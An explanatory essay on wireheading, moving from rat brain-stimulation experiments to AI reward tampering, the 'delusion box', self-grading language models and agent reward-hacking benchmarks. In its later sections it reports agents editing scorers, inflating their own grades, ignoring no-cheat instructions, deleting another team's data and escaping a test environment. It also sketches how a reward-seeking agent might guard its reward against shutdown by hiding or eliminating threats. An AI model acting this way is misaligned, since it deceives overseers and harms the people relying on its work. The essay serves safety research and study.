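In the popular version of these experiments, the rats pressed the lever until they died of hunger. The science fiction writer Larry Niven helped spread this version. His 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy* introduced the "wirehead", a person with an implant that stimulates the brain's pleasure centers, which is where the term "wireheading" comes from. Niven's wireheads usually die because they stop looking after themselves, and he explains them by describing rats that did the same.

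The story that rats will starve themselves for brain stimulation has some truth in it. In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds describes rats that had 45 minutes a day in a box with a food pedal, just long enough to eat a healthy meal. When he added a pedal for brain stimulation, they gave up food almost completely. They would have starved, he writes, but for "the benign intervention of the experimenter." The most often cited experiment is from Routtenberg and Lindy's *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (1965). According to Shizgal, the rats could get food only in a box where strong stimulation was also available, and they starved themselves working for the current.

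On this schedule, a rat that needs all 45 minutes to eat has to give up its whole day's stimulation for one meal. If both pedals worked around the clock, the same meal would take up 45 of 1,440 minutes, or about 3 percent of its pressing time. Rats on the short schedule did choose the current over food they badly needed, but that doesn't show that a rat with food always within reach would starve.

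The position of the electrode matters too. In 1965 G. Spies gave hungry rats a choice between food and brain stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, then known as the brain's "feeding center", chose stimulation even after long periods without food, but those with electrodes elsewhere did not. Spies suspected that the stimulation imitated the signal of having eaten, so that the rats no longer felt hungry.

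In *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, Rossi and Stutz (1978) limited 16 rats to one 30-minute session a day in which they could press a lever for water. For four days, a second lever in the same box gave brain stimulation. Eight rats almost entirely neglected the water, while the other eight kept drinking. When the researchers later repeated the test with food, the eight rats that had neglected water also neglected food.

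The researchers recorded when each rat stimulated itself. They then disconnected the stimulation lever and played the same pattern of current back into the rat's brain while it worked for food or water. If the current had been switching off hunger or thirst, the rats should have worked less, but they didn't. So the rats that neglected food were probably still hungry but too busy pressing the stimulation lever to eat.

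Seven of the eight that deprived themselves had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibers that runs through the hypothalamus. The eighth had its electrode in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons lie. None of the others had an electrode in either place. But the eight had also pressed faster for the current before the competition began, so it may have been a stronger reward for them. Rossi and Stutz acknowledged that they couldn't separate the effect of the reward's strength from that of the electrode's location.

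Varying the current within the same rat avoids part of this problem. Mogenson (1969), in *Effects of drugs on the preference between electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus and water*, tested eight rats that had gone 23 hours without water. At 20 to 30 microamperes, they pressed only for the current. At 12 to 20, they spent much of their time on the water lever, and some pressed it more than the lever for current. Adding sugar or saccharin to the water could also bring rats back to the water lever, even with the current at full strength. Lenoir's rats similarly chose saccharin over cocaine.

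Amphetamine, which raises dopamine, had the opposite effect. In four of the rats, average presses for the current rose from 641 to 1,428 in 15 minutes, while presses for water fell from 327 to fewer than one. Part of the fall was probably because amphetamine makes rats less inclined to drink. Mogenson's rats risked less than Rossi and Stutz's, because they got 45 minutes of free water in their home cages after each test.

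### Mice with a light switch

An electrode excites whatever cells lie near its tip, so these experiments can't show which neurons carry the reward. The electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle probably didn't excite many dopamine neurons directly. According to Shizgal, the fibers of those neurons are hard to excite this way, and the current more likely acts on other cells that connect to them.

The difference affects the usual explanation of self-stimulation, in which each burst of dopamine acts as a prediction error and raises the value of the lever. If nothing cancelled those errors, even a weak current should eventually drive the value to its maximum. But rats with long experience still prefer a stronger current to a weaker one. Shizgal suggests that the brain learns to expect the stimulation and sends a signal that cancels the dopamine neurons' response. That would be much harder if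 the stimulation acted directly on the dopamine neurons. It would then resemble the drug surge in Redish's model, which prediction can't cancel.

In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015) made dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area of mice respond to light, then gave the mice a lever that switched on a laser to stimulate those neurons directly. Each reward was 30 short bursts of light, which imitated the way the neurons fire for natural rewards. The mice could have up to 80 rewards in a two-hour session, and they were soon using them all within the first hour. After a month without the laser, they pressed the lever eagerly for the light cue that used to accompany the laser.

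Injecting the mice with cocaine beforehand made them press much less, as if the drug had already supplied some of what they were working for. They also adjusted their rate of pressing to the amount of stimulation each press gave, as animals do with drug doses. So even direct stimulation of dopamine neurons didn't produce an unlimited appetite.

The researchers then paired every third reward with a half-second foot shock, preceded by a warning signal. They ran the same test on mice that worked for cocaine or sugar. They counted a mouse as resistant if its rewards fell by less than 20 percent and sensitive if they fell by more than 80 percent.

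| Reward | Mice | Kept pressing | Stopped | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on dopamine neurons | 34 | 23 (68%) | 10 | 1 |
| Cocaine | 22 | 5 (23%) | 16 | 1 |
| Sugar | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |

Pascoli and colleagues suggest that stimulating dopamine neurons directly may be more addictive than any drug. Their results are consistent with this, but cocaine acts more slowly than laser stimulation, and nobody knows what dose would be a fair match. The comparison with sugar is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the mice offered sugar had all the food they wanted, and starving mice might have tolerated the shock to get it.

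The split among the laser mice is harder to explain. The two groups had learned at the same speed, worked about equally hard when the laser required more presses, and were equally sensitive to heat. One small difference was that, by the end of training, the resistant mice pressed more during the five-second delay between the last required press and the laser, when pressing had no effect.

The resistant mice also had more active neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps weigh choices. When the researchers used a drug to quiet this region in 16 new mice, only 5 resisted the shock. Without the drug, 14 of the same mice did. The sessions with the drug always came first, so some of the increase may have come from practice. But in the first group, which was shocked without the drug, 23 of 34 mice resisted, a much higher share than 5 of 16.

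A follow-up, *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (Pascoli, 2018), reports that the connection from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum had become lastingly stronger in mice that kept pressing despite the shock. Strengthening this connection in mice that had stopped because of the shock made them press compulsively, and weakening it in the persistent mice had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the connection causes the persistence. The stimulation alone doesn't determine what an animal will do, since mice with the same laser and training differed in how another part of the brain responded to punishment.

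### Pressing and pleasure

Rapid pressing for brain stimulation is poor evidence that an animal is enjoying itself, or even that it would choose to stay where the current is available. Most people who watch a rat stimulate itself assume that it feels wonderful, as Olds did when he wrote that his first rat had "an excited and happy look". But the psychologist Warren Roberts found brain sites where an animal would press rapidly for the current as long as it had to stay in the box, and would escape as soon as it found a way out.

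Robinson and Berridge interpret self-stimulation as wanting. If the current made rats like things more, the rats should show more signs of liking when they taste food with the current on. They don't, and they may show fewer when some brain sites are stimulated. The neuroscientist Roy Wise disagrees. He thinks pleasure normally accompanies the state that makes animals seek rewards, though he accepts that it doesn't have to.

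*Pleasure Centers in the Brain* describes patients who had electrodes implanted during treatment for severe psychosis, Parkinson's disease, or pain that nothing else relieved. Some had cancer and had depended on morphine. Olds calls their reports "often confused" but repeatedly positive, and says that patients who stimulated themselves were happier and deteriorated less than had ever been possible with drugs. However, he was an enthusiast and gives no figures.

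Shizgal cites early reports by C. W. Sem-Jacobsen in 1959 and the psychiatrist Robert Heath in 1964 that include patients' descriptions of pleasure. Morten Kringelbach and Berridge have questioned how to interpret such descriptions. If the current produces wanting, a patient might feel an irresistible urge to press a button again and again, whether or not the result feels good. Studies of drugs make this plausible. Reducing people's dopamine lowers their craving for a drug without consistently lowering the euphoria they report. In another study, how persistently people worked for a drug did not match how much pleasure they said it gave them.

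The patients' illnesses make their reports even harder to interpret. Someone in constant pain may press a button because it brings relief, and may reasonably call that relief pleasant. They also want the relief when they reflect on it, so the stimulation serves their own goals. Treating such a patient as a human version of the rat that ignores its food would be misleading.

Better evidence would require healthy volunteers, but few people could justify operating on them. Olds warned that wires left in the brain for a long time create scar tissue, where epileptic seizures can begin. He concluded that doctors would use the method only on people who urgently needed treatment. As long as that remains true, nearly everyone who can describe how the stimulation feels will have been seriously ill when they received it.

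### Why a better planner would eat

Rats don't seek brain stimulation until they have had some, because they have neither evolved nor learned to expect it. Carol Kornblith, who worked in Olds's laboratory, briefly stimulated rats in the part of an enclosure they liked least, and it often became the part they liked best. Two seconds of current could change their behavior for as long as seven days. Rats treat the current as they would a rich source of food, and learn to value whatever leads to it. For example, they will press a pedal that delivers no current up to 100 times to get access to one that does.

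The starving rat, though, gets less reward than it could, because it dies and can no longer press the pedal. Suppose a rat has an hour a day in the box, needs half of it to eat, and will die after ten days without food. If it never eats, it gets ten hours of stimulation in all. If it eats every day, it gets half an hour a day, reaches ten hours on the twentieth day, and can go on for the rest of its life.

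Whether starving pays depends on how steeply the rat discounts the future. Let γ be the discount from one day to the next, and treat the life of the rat that eats as endless, to keep the sum simple. In hours of stimulation, the two plans are worth

never eating: 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹ = (1 − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ)

eating daily: 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5/(1 − γ)

Eating is better if γ¹⁰ is more than 0.5, so γ must be above about 0.93. A rat that values tomorrow's stimulation 10 percent less than today's would do better, by its own reckoning, to starve, while one that values it 5 percent less should eat. These numbers are invented, and real rats probably don't foresee their own deaths.

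An agent that could plan further ahead would eat, sleep and maintain the wiring, since this would bring it more stimulation later. It might still have low evolutionary fitness if self-stimulation left it no time to raise young. But it would look healthy, and an observer waiting for it to waste away would not notice anything wrong.

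## When an artificial agent would seize its own reward signal

A rat would have to foresee its own death to understand why it should stop pressing the lever and eat. Engineers could build an artificial agent that plans that far ahead. Researchers have worked out in theory when such an agent would take over its own reward signal and what it would do next. More recently, they have let language models set their own scores.

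### Collecting points and changing the score

In 2016, two researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to finish the course, but it earned its reward by picking up items along the track. The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021) describes how the program found a place where it could skid in circles, picking up items each time round, and never finished the race.

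This is reward hacking, though the article calls it wireheading. The program did pick up the items, and the game counted them correctly, but the researchers had rewarded the wrong thing. Wireheading would mean changing the score directly. Some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run any code by making the right sequence of moves, and a capable enough program could use it to set the score to any value.

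*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the Mario bug as an example of tampering with the reward function. An agent can also feed the function false information without changing it. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and stop driving. Both kinds of tampering are wireheading in the sense used here.

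In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) treat wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, but it can be hard to tell apart from other cases. They mention a robot hand that learned to hover between a camera and an object so that it seemed to have grasped the object, and they class this as ordinary reward hacking. But the hand was interfering with what the camera could see, which makes this case similar to that of the car with the GPS bug. Everitt and colleagues would ask whether the hand had changed the camera's view in ways the designers didn't mean to allow.

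The two problems need different repairs. The researchers could have fixed the boat's behavior by rewarding it for finishing the race, but a better reward rule doesn't help if the agent can overwrite the rule.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that gives an agent complete control over what it observes. Everything the agent receives from the world, including its reward, passes through the box. At first the box changes nothing, but at every step the agent can reprogram it, and from then on the agent sees whatever the new program produces.

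They asked which of four idealized agents would use the box. All four have unlimited computing power and learn by weighing every world that a computer program could generate, but they differ in what they try to get.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Its reward signal | Sets its reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Shows itself the goal |
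| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Shows itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | What its observations rule out about the world | Mostly leaves it alone |

The reward-seeking agent is an ordinary reinforcement learner, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r its average reward per step without the box. Trying the box is worth at least P per step. Not trying it is worth r if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box by the time

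P > 1/(2 − r).

If honest work earns a reward of 0.8, then by this calculation the agent switches to seizing its reward signal once it is 83 percent sure that the box exists. It may well switch earlier, because the calculation assumes that honest work would earn the maximum reward in a world without a box.

The goal-seeking agent can have reason to try the box even when the box is much less likely to work. In Ring and Orseau's version, each step of delay halves the goal's value. If the goal takes ten steps of real work and the box can fake it in one, the box is worth trying whenever its chance of working is above 1 in 512.

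The knowledge-seeking agent is different because it can't learn anything about the world from the output of a box it programmed itself. Suppose a room contains one of eight objects, all equally likely. If the agent looks inside, it rules out seven of them. If it instead programs the box to show a piano, it sees a piano, but any of the eight could still be in the room.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best design for a general artificial intelligence. This seems premature, because they make the argument for an agent that already knows which world it is in, and only expect that one still learning would behave similarly. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard points out that their arguments about the other three agents are not complete proofs either, and that the knowledge-seeking agent has very specialized aims. Such an agent would be of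 little use to someone who wants a kitchen cleaned, for example.

Of the three agents that use the box, only the reward-seeker still sees the world accurately, because it can replace its reward and leave its observations unchanged. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see what is happening around them. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker to a person who uses drugs, except that it loses none of its ability to reason.

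### Why a wireheader might guard its box

Using the box could be risky. The people who wanted the work done may notice that it has stopped, and switch the agent off.

Suppose the box yields 1 per step and honest work yields 0.8, and the discount is 0.99. With no risk, the box is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and honest work is worth 80. Now suppose that each step with the box carries a probability h of ending all reward for good. The agent gets the next step's reward only if it survives this one, so the box is worth

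1/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

With h at 0.5 percent, that comes to about 67, and the agent does better by working honestly. The two options are equally good when h is about 0.25 percent.

The agent's third option is to make the box safe before using it. The last column of the table gives the largest number of steps worth spending on this, if the agent earns nothing in the meantime and removes a 0.5 percent risk completely.

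| Discount | Honest work | Box without risk | Box with 0.5% risk | Break-even risk | Steps worth spending on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 | 9.6 | 2.8% | 0 |
| 0.99 | 80 | 100 | 67 | 0.25% | 22 |
| 0.999 | 800 | 1,000 | 167 | 0.025% | 223 |

A short-sighted agent uses the box as it is. A far-sighted agent is more easily deterred by danger, but it will put far more effort into reducing that danger if it can.

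Ring and Orseau reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In their model, the environment can rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. They consider a simple case in which the only possible change turns the agent into a program that gets no reward. Until that happens, a reward-seeking agent can give itself the maximum reward at every step. The reward it can get then depends only on how long its code stays unchanged, so it behaves exactly like an agent built only to survive. They suggest that an agent might protect itself by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

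Other writers expect a wireheading agent to be harmless because it would stop doing anything. Tomasik (2014) gives the example of a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb forever. He thinks simple reinforcement learners that stumbled on such a reward would generally get stuck and accomplish little. According to The Next Web, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that a very capable agent might instead put all its cunning into "reducing the risk of future disruption" to its reward. The introductory website AISafety.info describes both outcomes as possible.

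These views are mostly about different agents. Tomasik's robot doesn't plan, so it can't protect its bulb from someone about to unscrew it. Bostrom's agent plans far ahead and understands what people might do. It might even keep cleaning the kitchen so that nobody has a reason to investigate.

How much trouble the agent would cause depends on how far ahead it looks and how easily it can act. With a discount factor of 0.99, removing a one-in-a-million risk per step of losing the box gains the agent only about a hundredth of one step's reward, which would hardly be worth a fight. With a discount factor of 0.999999, the same risk halves the value of the box. A very powerful agent might find even a small gain worth taking, because it would need so little effort.

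### Judging plans by the present reward function

An agent has less reason to rewrite its reward function if it uses its current function to judge the results. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 2007, while designing agents that could change any part of their own code. Everitt and colleagues set out what this approach requires.

A standard agent adds up the rewards it expects to receive, using whatever reward function will be in place at the time. In the example above, it would expect 100 from rewriting the function to give 1 for everything. The redesigned agent also predicts that it would sit idle after the change, but it scores that future with its present function. If the present function gives nothing for idleness, the agent values the rewrite at 0 and doing the task at 80, as before.

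Tomasik describes the same difference as whether an agent evaluates an action before or after taking it. He compares it to a version of Robert Nozick's thought experiment in which an experience machine would make people believe that they, their families and the world were all perfectly happy. Nobody inside would complain, but many people would refuse to go in because they care now about how their children will really be.

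An agent that protects its reward function also protects the mistakes in it. Everitt and colleagues show this with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1.

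| How the agent plans | What it does | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Counts future rewards by whatever function is then in place | Switches both rewards to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses the present function, and expects any change to alter its later behavior | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Uses the present function, and plans as if that function will always guide it | Walks past the user and ignores the tiles | Diamonds |

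The agent in the last row does what the user wants because it doesn't plan for being corrected. It sets out to collect rocks, and on the way the user changes its reward function to reward collecting diamonds instead. But it may waste effort by pushing rocks into the goal area that it then has to remove after a correction. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage.

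The argument depends on assumptions that could easily fail. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the function, the agent might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. Another is that the function scores the state of the world, not its own contents. For the agent in the middle row, the argument also assumes that the function carries no information about the world. Otherwise the agent might tamper with it just to see how the user reacts.

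Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat what the user wants as a fact to discover. Such an agent can't raise its reward by distorting the evidence, any more than someone can lose weight by adjusting the scales. It can only gain by making the evidence more informative, which is usually good but could lead it to interrogate the user by force. The designer also has to specify in advance how the user's behavior reveals what they want. If that specification is wrong, the agent may ignore a genuine correction.

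In another version, the agent works out what reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe course of action, and then pursues that reward function. The agent doesn't have to model how the user's wishes show in their behavior, but it has to predict a situation that never happened. It may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in that situation.

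### Rewards about the world

None of this stops an agent from feeding false observations to its current reward function. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby squares and earns reward for the diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can visit a tile that adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by filling its whole view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area, which it can do without altering the reward function.

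Hibbard's remedy is to define the agent's utility over its model of the world instead of its observations. If the agent tapes a picture to its own lens, its model includes the picture. Its estimate of how many diamonds are in the goal area therefore doesn't go up, and neither does its reward. The agent still needs observations to keep the model accurate.

In people, the parts of the brain that choose actions seem to be partly separate from the parts that form beliefs. They have no direct control over beliefs. Tomasik points out that someone running from a predator can't simply decide to believe that they are relaxing on a beach. But people can influence their beliefs indirectly, such as by joining a cult or reading only news that agrees with them.

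The remedy needs an accurate model of the world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* answers that an agent with a bad model will have worse problems anyway, and gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves. This reply is fair for gross errors but less convincing for subtle ones, since a model could be good enough for the agent to function and still be wrong about whether the job is done.

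The reward function also has to read the agent's beliefs correctly, which may be the hardest part. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that might record 90 percent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model might record the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage exactly the wrong behavior in the second. If the function misreads some beliefs, the agent can also collect reward by coming to hold those beliefs. The agent must also sometimes be able to observe whether it is making progress, because otherwise its beliefs won't contain the information the reward function needs.

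Under the assumptions Everitt and colleagues make, combining the two remedies removes the incentive to tamper with either the reward function or its inputs. Yampolskiy was more pessimistic a few years earlier in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, concluding that wireheading was still an unsolved problem for self-improving machines above a certain level of ability, though many people thought such machines would choose not to do it. The later work resolves this problem only for agents that engineers have managed to build to these designs. Neither remedy would have helped with the boat, because it could collect its reward without tampering with anything.

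### Language models that grade their own work

Companies increasingly have language models judge and improve their own answers. If the grade a model gives its own answer is also its training reward, the model has something very like a delusion box.

Africa and Ting first consider an agent that can always set its reward to the maximum of 1, while honest work brings at most r, which is less than 1. They prove that the agent gives up at least 1 − r in reward with every step of honest work, however much or little it cares about the future. The proof assumes that the agent can always manipulate its reward, so it leaves out the risk of someone switching the agent off.

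They then trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in a sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The model received a reward after each answer, and the training algorithm made answers more likely if they had earned more than the recent average.

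In the control condition, the reward was an outside measure of how good the answer was. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward still came from the outside measure. In the self-grade condition, the model's own grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same instructions, so any difference between them should come from using the grade as the reward.

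The summaries gave the clearest result. In the self-grade condition, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of its summaries was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The quality scores are low partly because they measure how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words.

The models also overrated their summaries when they had nothing to gain. In the honest condition, the average grade was about 0.55 higher than the measured quality, compared with 0.92 in the self-grade condition, so more than half of the inflation might have occurred without the incentive. On film reviews, the gap was about 0.20 in the self-grade condition and around zero or below in the honest one. The film reviews are better evidence for the effect of the reward, even though the gap is smaller, because they have a clear right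 answer.

Mistral still got about 75 percent of the arithmetic right while inflating its own grades. Answering accurately didn't lower its reward, since it could give itself a high grade either way.

This is wireheading in the sense that the models wrote their own reward, but it doesn't show that they understood what they were doing. High grades earned high reward, so the algorithm made high grades more common, and a model that didn't know it was in training would have changed in the same way. Separating the grades from the reward removed most of the problem at this scale. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for more capable models, which might inflate their grades to influence whether people trust or deploy them.

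### Agents that cheat on their tests

More capable models now work as agents that write code and run programs. Their success often depends on passing automated tests, which they may be able to edit. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, built a benchmark for agents that do machine-learning work, where success depends on a single score. The benchmark separately records when an agent tampers with the program that calculates the score, whereas most other measurements combine such tampering with other kinds of cheating.

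Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step tasks that contained shortcuts. An agent could skip a check, work out the answer from stray information in the files, or alter a function used in its evaluation. The share of runs in which a model used a shortcut ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for a DeepSeek model.

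Agents often explain the shortcut as they take it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Thaman's finding that the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72 percent of the episodes. Thaman thinks the models often treated an exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. The overview also reports that agents sometimes reason openly about fooling the grader, and break instructions not to cheat even while referring to those instructions.

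Further training doesn't necessarily help. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned simple grid worlds into text for language models to play. Each world has a reward that the model sees and a hidden measure of what the designers want. Even without training on the task, models did well on the visible reward and badly on the hidden measure. Reinforcement learning on the visible reward widened the gap. The models were already good enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one.

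Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated, and 34 percent still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

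The cheating carried over to new tasks. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new task with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. These agents passed an automated check without doing the work, so this too is evidence about reward hacking in general.

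The most recent comparison of models comes from *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

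| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the difference between the top two models means little, but the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be luck. A low rate in these scenarios also doesn't guarantee good behavior elsewhere. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Even that was closer to cheating on the evaluation than to tampering with how it was scored.

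Gray Swan's rates measure reward hacking, not how often a model would wirehead. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. It freed the space it needed without tampering with the score.

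## Whether an agent trained by reward comes to seek reward

The delusion box tempts an agent only if the agent seeks reward, and training it with reward doesn't guarantee that it will. A similar question about people and pleasure is much older. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1780 that nature has placed us under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (Garson, 2016) distinguishes two ways pleasure could govern people.

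According to *inferential hedonism*, people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and freedom from pain, so they want a warm meal or a friend's recovery because they have worked out that it will feel good. According to *reinforcement hedonism*, people may want the meal or the recovery for its own sake, but such desires last only because satisfying them brings pleasure. On this view, if helping friends had never felt good, people would soon have stopped wanting to do it.

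The pleasure can come from merely thinking about what one desires. A monk may want sex all his life without ever having it because, Garson says, he enjoys imagining it. This makes reinforcement hedonism hard to refute, since most lasting desires are pleasant to think about. But Garson says it would count against the theory if something else caused both the pleasure and the strengthening of the desire, because pleasure would then not explain why the desire got stronger. This could well be the case, since rats in the blocking experiments learned about a cue because researchers switched on their dopamine neurons, and dopamine doesn't seem to cause pleasure.

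Inferential hedonism also has problems. Someone can crave revenge while knowing that they won't enjoy it. Some Parkinson's patients go to great lengths to get more L-dopa without liking it much. But Garson notes that nobody has clearly documented a person who strongly wanted something and expected no pleasure at all from it.

In 1998 the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson added the argument that selection should have favored parents who simply want their child to do well over parents who care for the child only to feel good. A parent of the second kind will stop if she comes to believe that caring doesn't feel good, and the simpler desire should use no more energy in the brain. Stephen Stich replied that the hedonist parent would be just as reliable if nothing could shake her belief that caring is pleasant. Garson answers that this belief is still an extra part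 that a mutation could break. The evolutionary argument is reasonable but not decisive, because selection doesn't always find the best design.

### What pleasure might be for

Garson finds support for reinforcement hedonism in the psychologist Anthony Dickinson's *hedonic interface theory*. Dickinson thinks two systems control behavior. One consists of reflexes, habits and learned associations, and responds to bodily needs. The other consists of beliefs and goals, and is more flexible but can adopt goals that harm the body. In his theory, pleasure and displeasure connect the two systems by raising or lowering the value of a goal according to how the body reacts when the animal reaches it.

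In one experiment, Dickinson gave a rat sugar water and made it sick some hours later. The next time, the rat still went after the sugar water, but it felt sick as soon as it tasted it and quickly lost interest. Its body had already connected sugar water with sickness, but its goal didn't change until the taste made it nauseous.

On this theory, pleasure adjusts what an animal wants without being the thing it wants. But Garson concedes that the experiment doesn't rule out inferential hedonism. The rat might have pursued sugar water because it expected pleasure, and stopped when it learned not to expect any. Garson prefers the other reading because he thinks there are separate reasons to reject inferential hedonism.

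### Reward as a cause of behavior

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued similarly that reward changes how an artificial agent behaves, but that the agent needn't be trying to get it. He called an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. He thought training would not generally produce such agents.

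His argument is mainly about policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust how likely an agent is to take each action. Suppose a robot picks up a piece of trash with probability p, and a person presses a button to reward it when it does. After each rewarded pickup, a simple training program raises the log-odds of picking up trash, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by

learning rate × reward × (1 − p).

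If the learning rate and the reward are both 1, two rewarded pickups raise the chance of another from 20 percent to 36 and then 51 percent. The reward appears only in the training program's calculation, and the robot doesn't need to sense or represent it.

The update strengthens whatever in the robot's network led to the pickup, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Suppose the robot later discovers that the button changes its behavior. It has never pressed the button, so training has never strengthened pressing it. If the robot now aims to put trash away, it also has a reason not to press the button, because pressing would make it more inclined to press again, and the trash would stay on the floor.

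Turner argued that training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward as for seeking reward itself. This was a reply to the objection that training keeps whatever gets the most reward, so it ought to produce agents that seek reward. For example, if an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for going to red objects. Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a real case in 2022, in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right.

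Which of these correlates of reward an agent learns to pursue seems to depend on which stands out. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks, tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drive how an agent's behavior carries over to new situations. This supports Turner as long as the trash is more conspicuous than the button. If an agent's tasks are full of signs of a grader, the grader itself might stand out more.

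### The electrode and the experience machine

A person who has never tried a brain electrode, and doesn't want one, fits Turner's account well. She may know that the current could be more rewarding than anything in her life, but no experience has taught her to seek it. She has learned to care about her dog and her work, and she can foresee that with the electrode she might neglect both.

Some mathematical proofs show that a reinforcement learner will find the most rewarding course of action, but they assume conditions that an animal's life doesn't meet. For example, the learner must try every action often enough, and an animal that tried every possible action would soon be dead. Turner points out that under the proofs' assumptions, anyone would eventually set off for the other side of the world to get a sufficiently rewarding drug.

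She might not stay indifferent after trying it, however. In Olds's laboratory, two seconds of current could change a rat's behavior for days. Turner accepts that an agent which happened to press its reward button early in training would become more likely to press it again. He recommends keeping the button away from the agent until it can predict what pressing it would do.

People also have practical reasons to refuse an electrode, such as the risks of brain surgery. The experience machine Robert Nozick imagined in 1974 avoids those risks and could provide any experience someone liked. A person who ultimately wanted only pleasure should get in. Nozick thought we wouldn't, because we want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them.

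A common objection is that people who refuse to enter the machine may simply prefer the life they already have. To test this, one could ask people to imagine that they have always been in the machine and may now leave for a real life they know nothing about. Someone who would refuse both to enter and to leave seems to care more about familiarity than reality.

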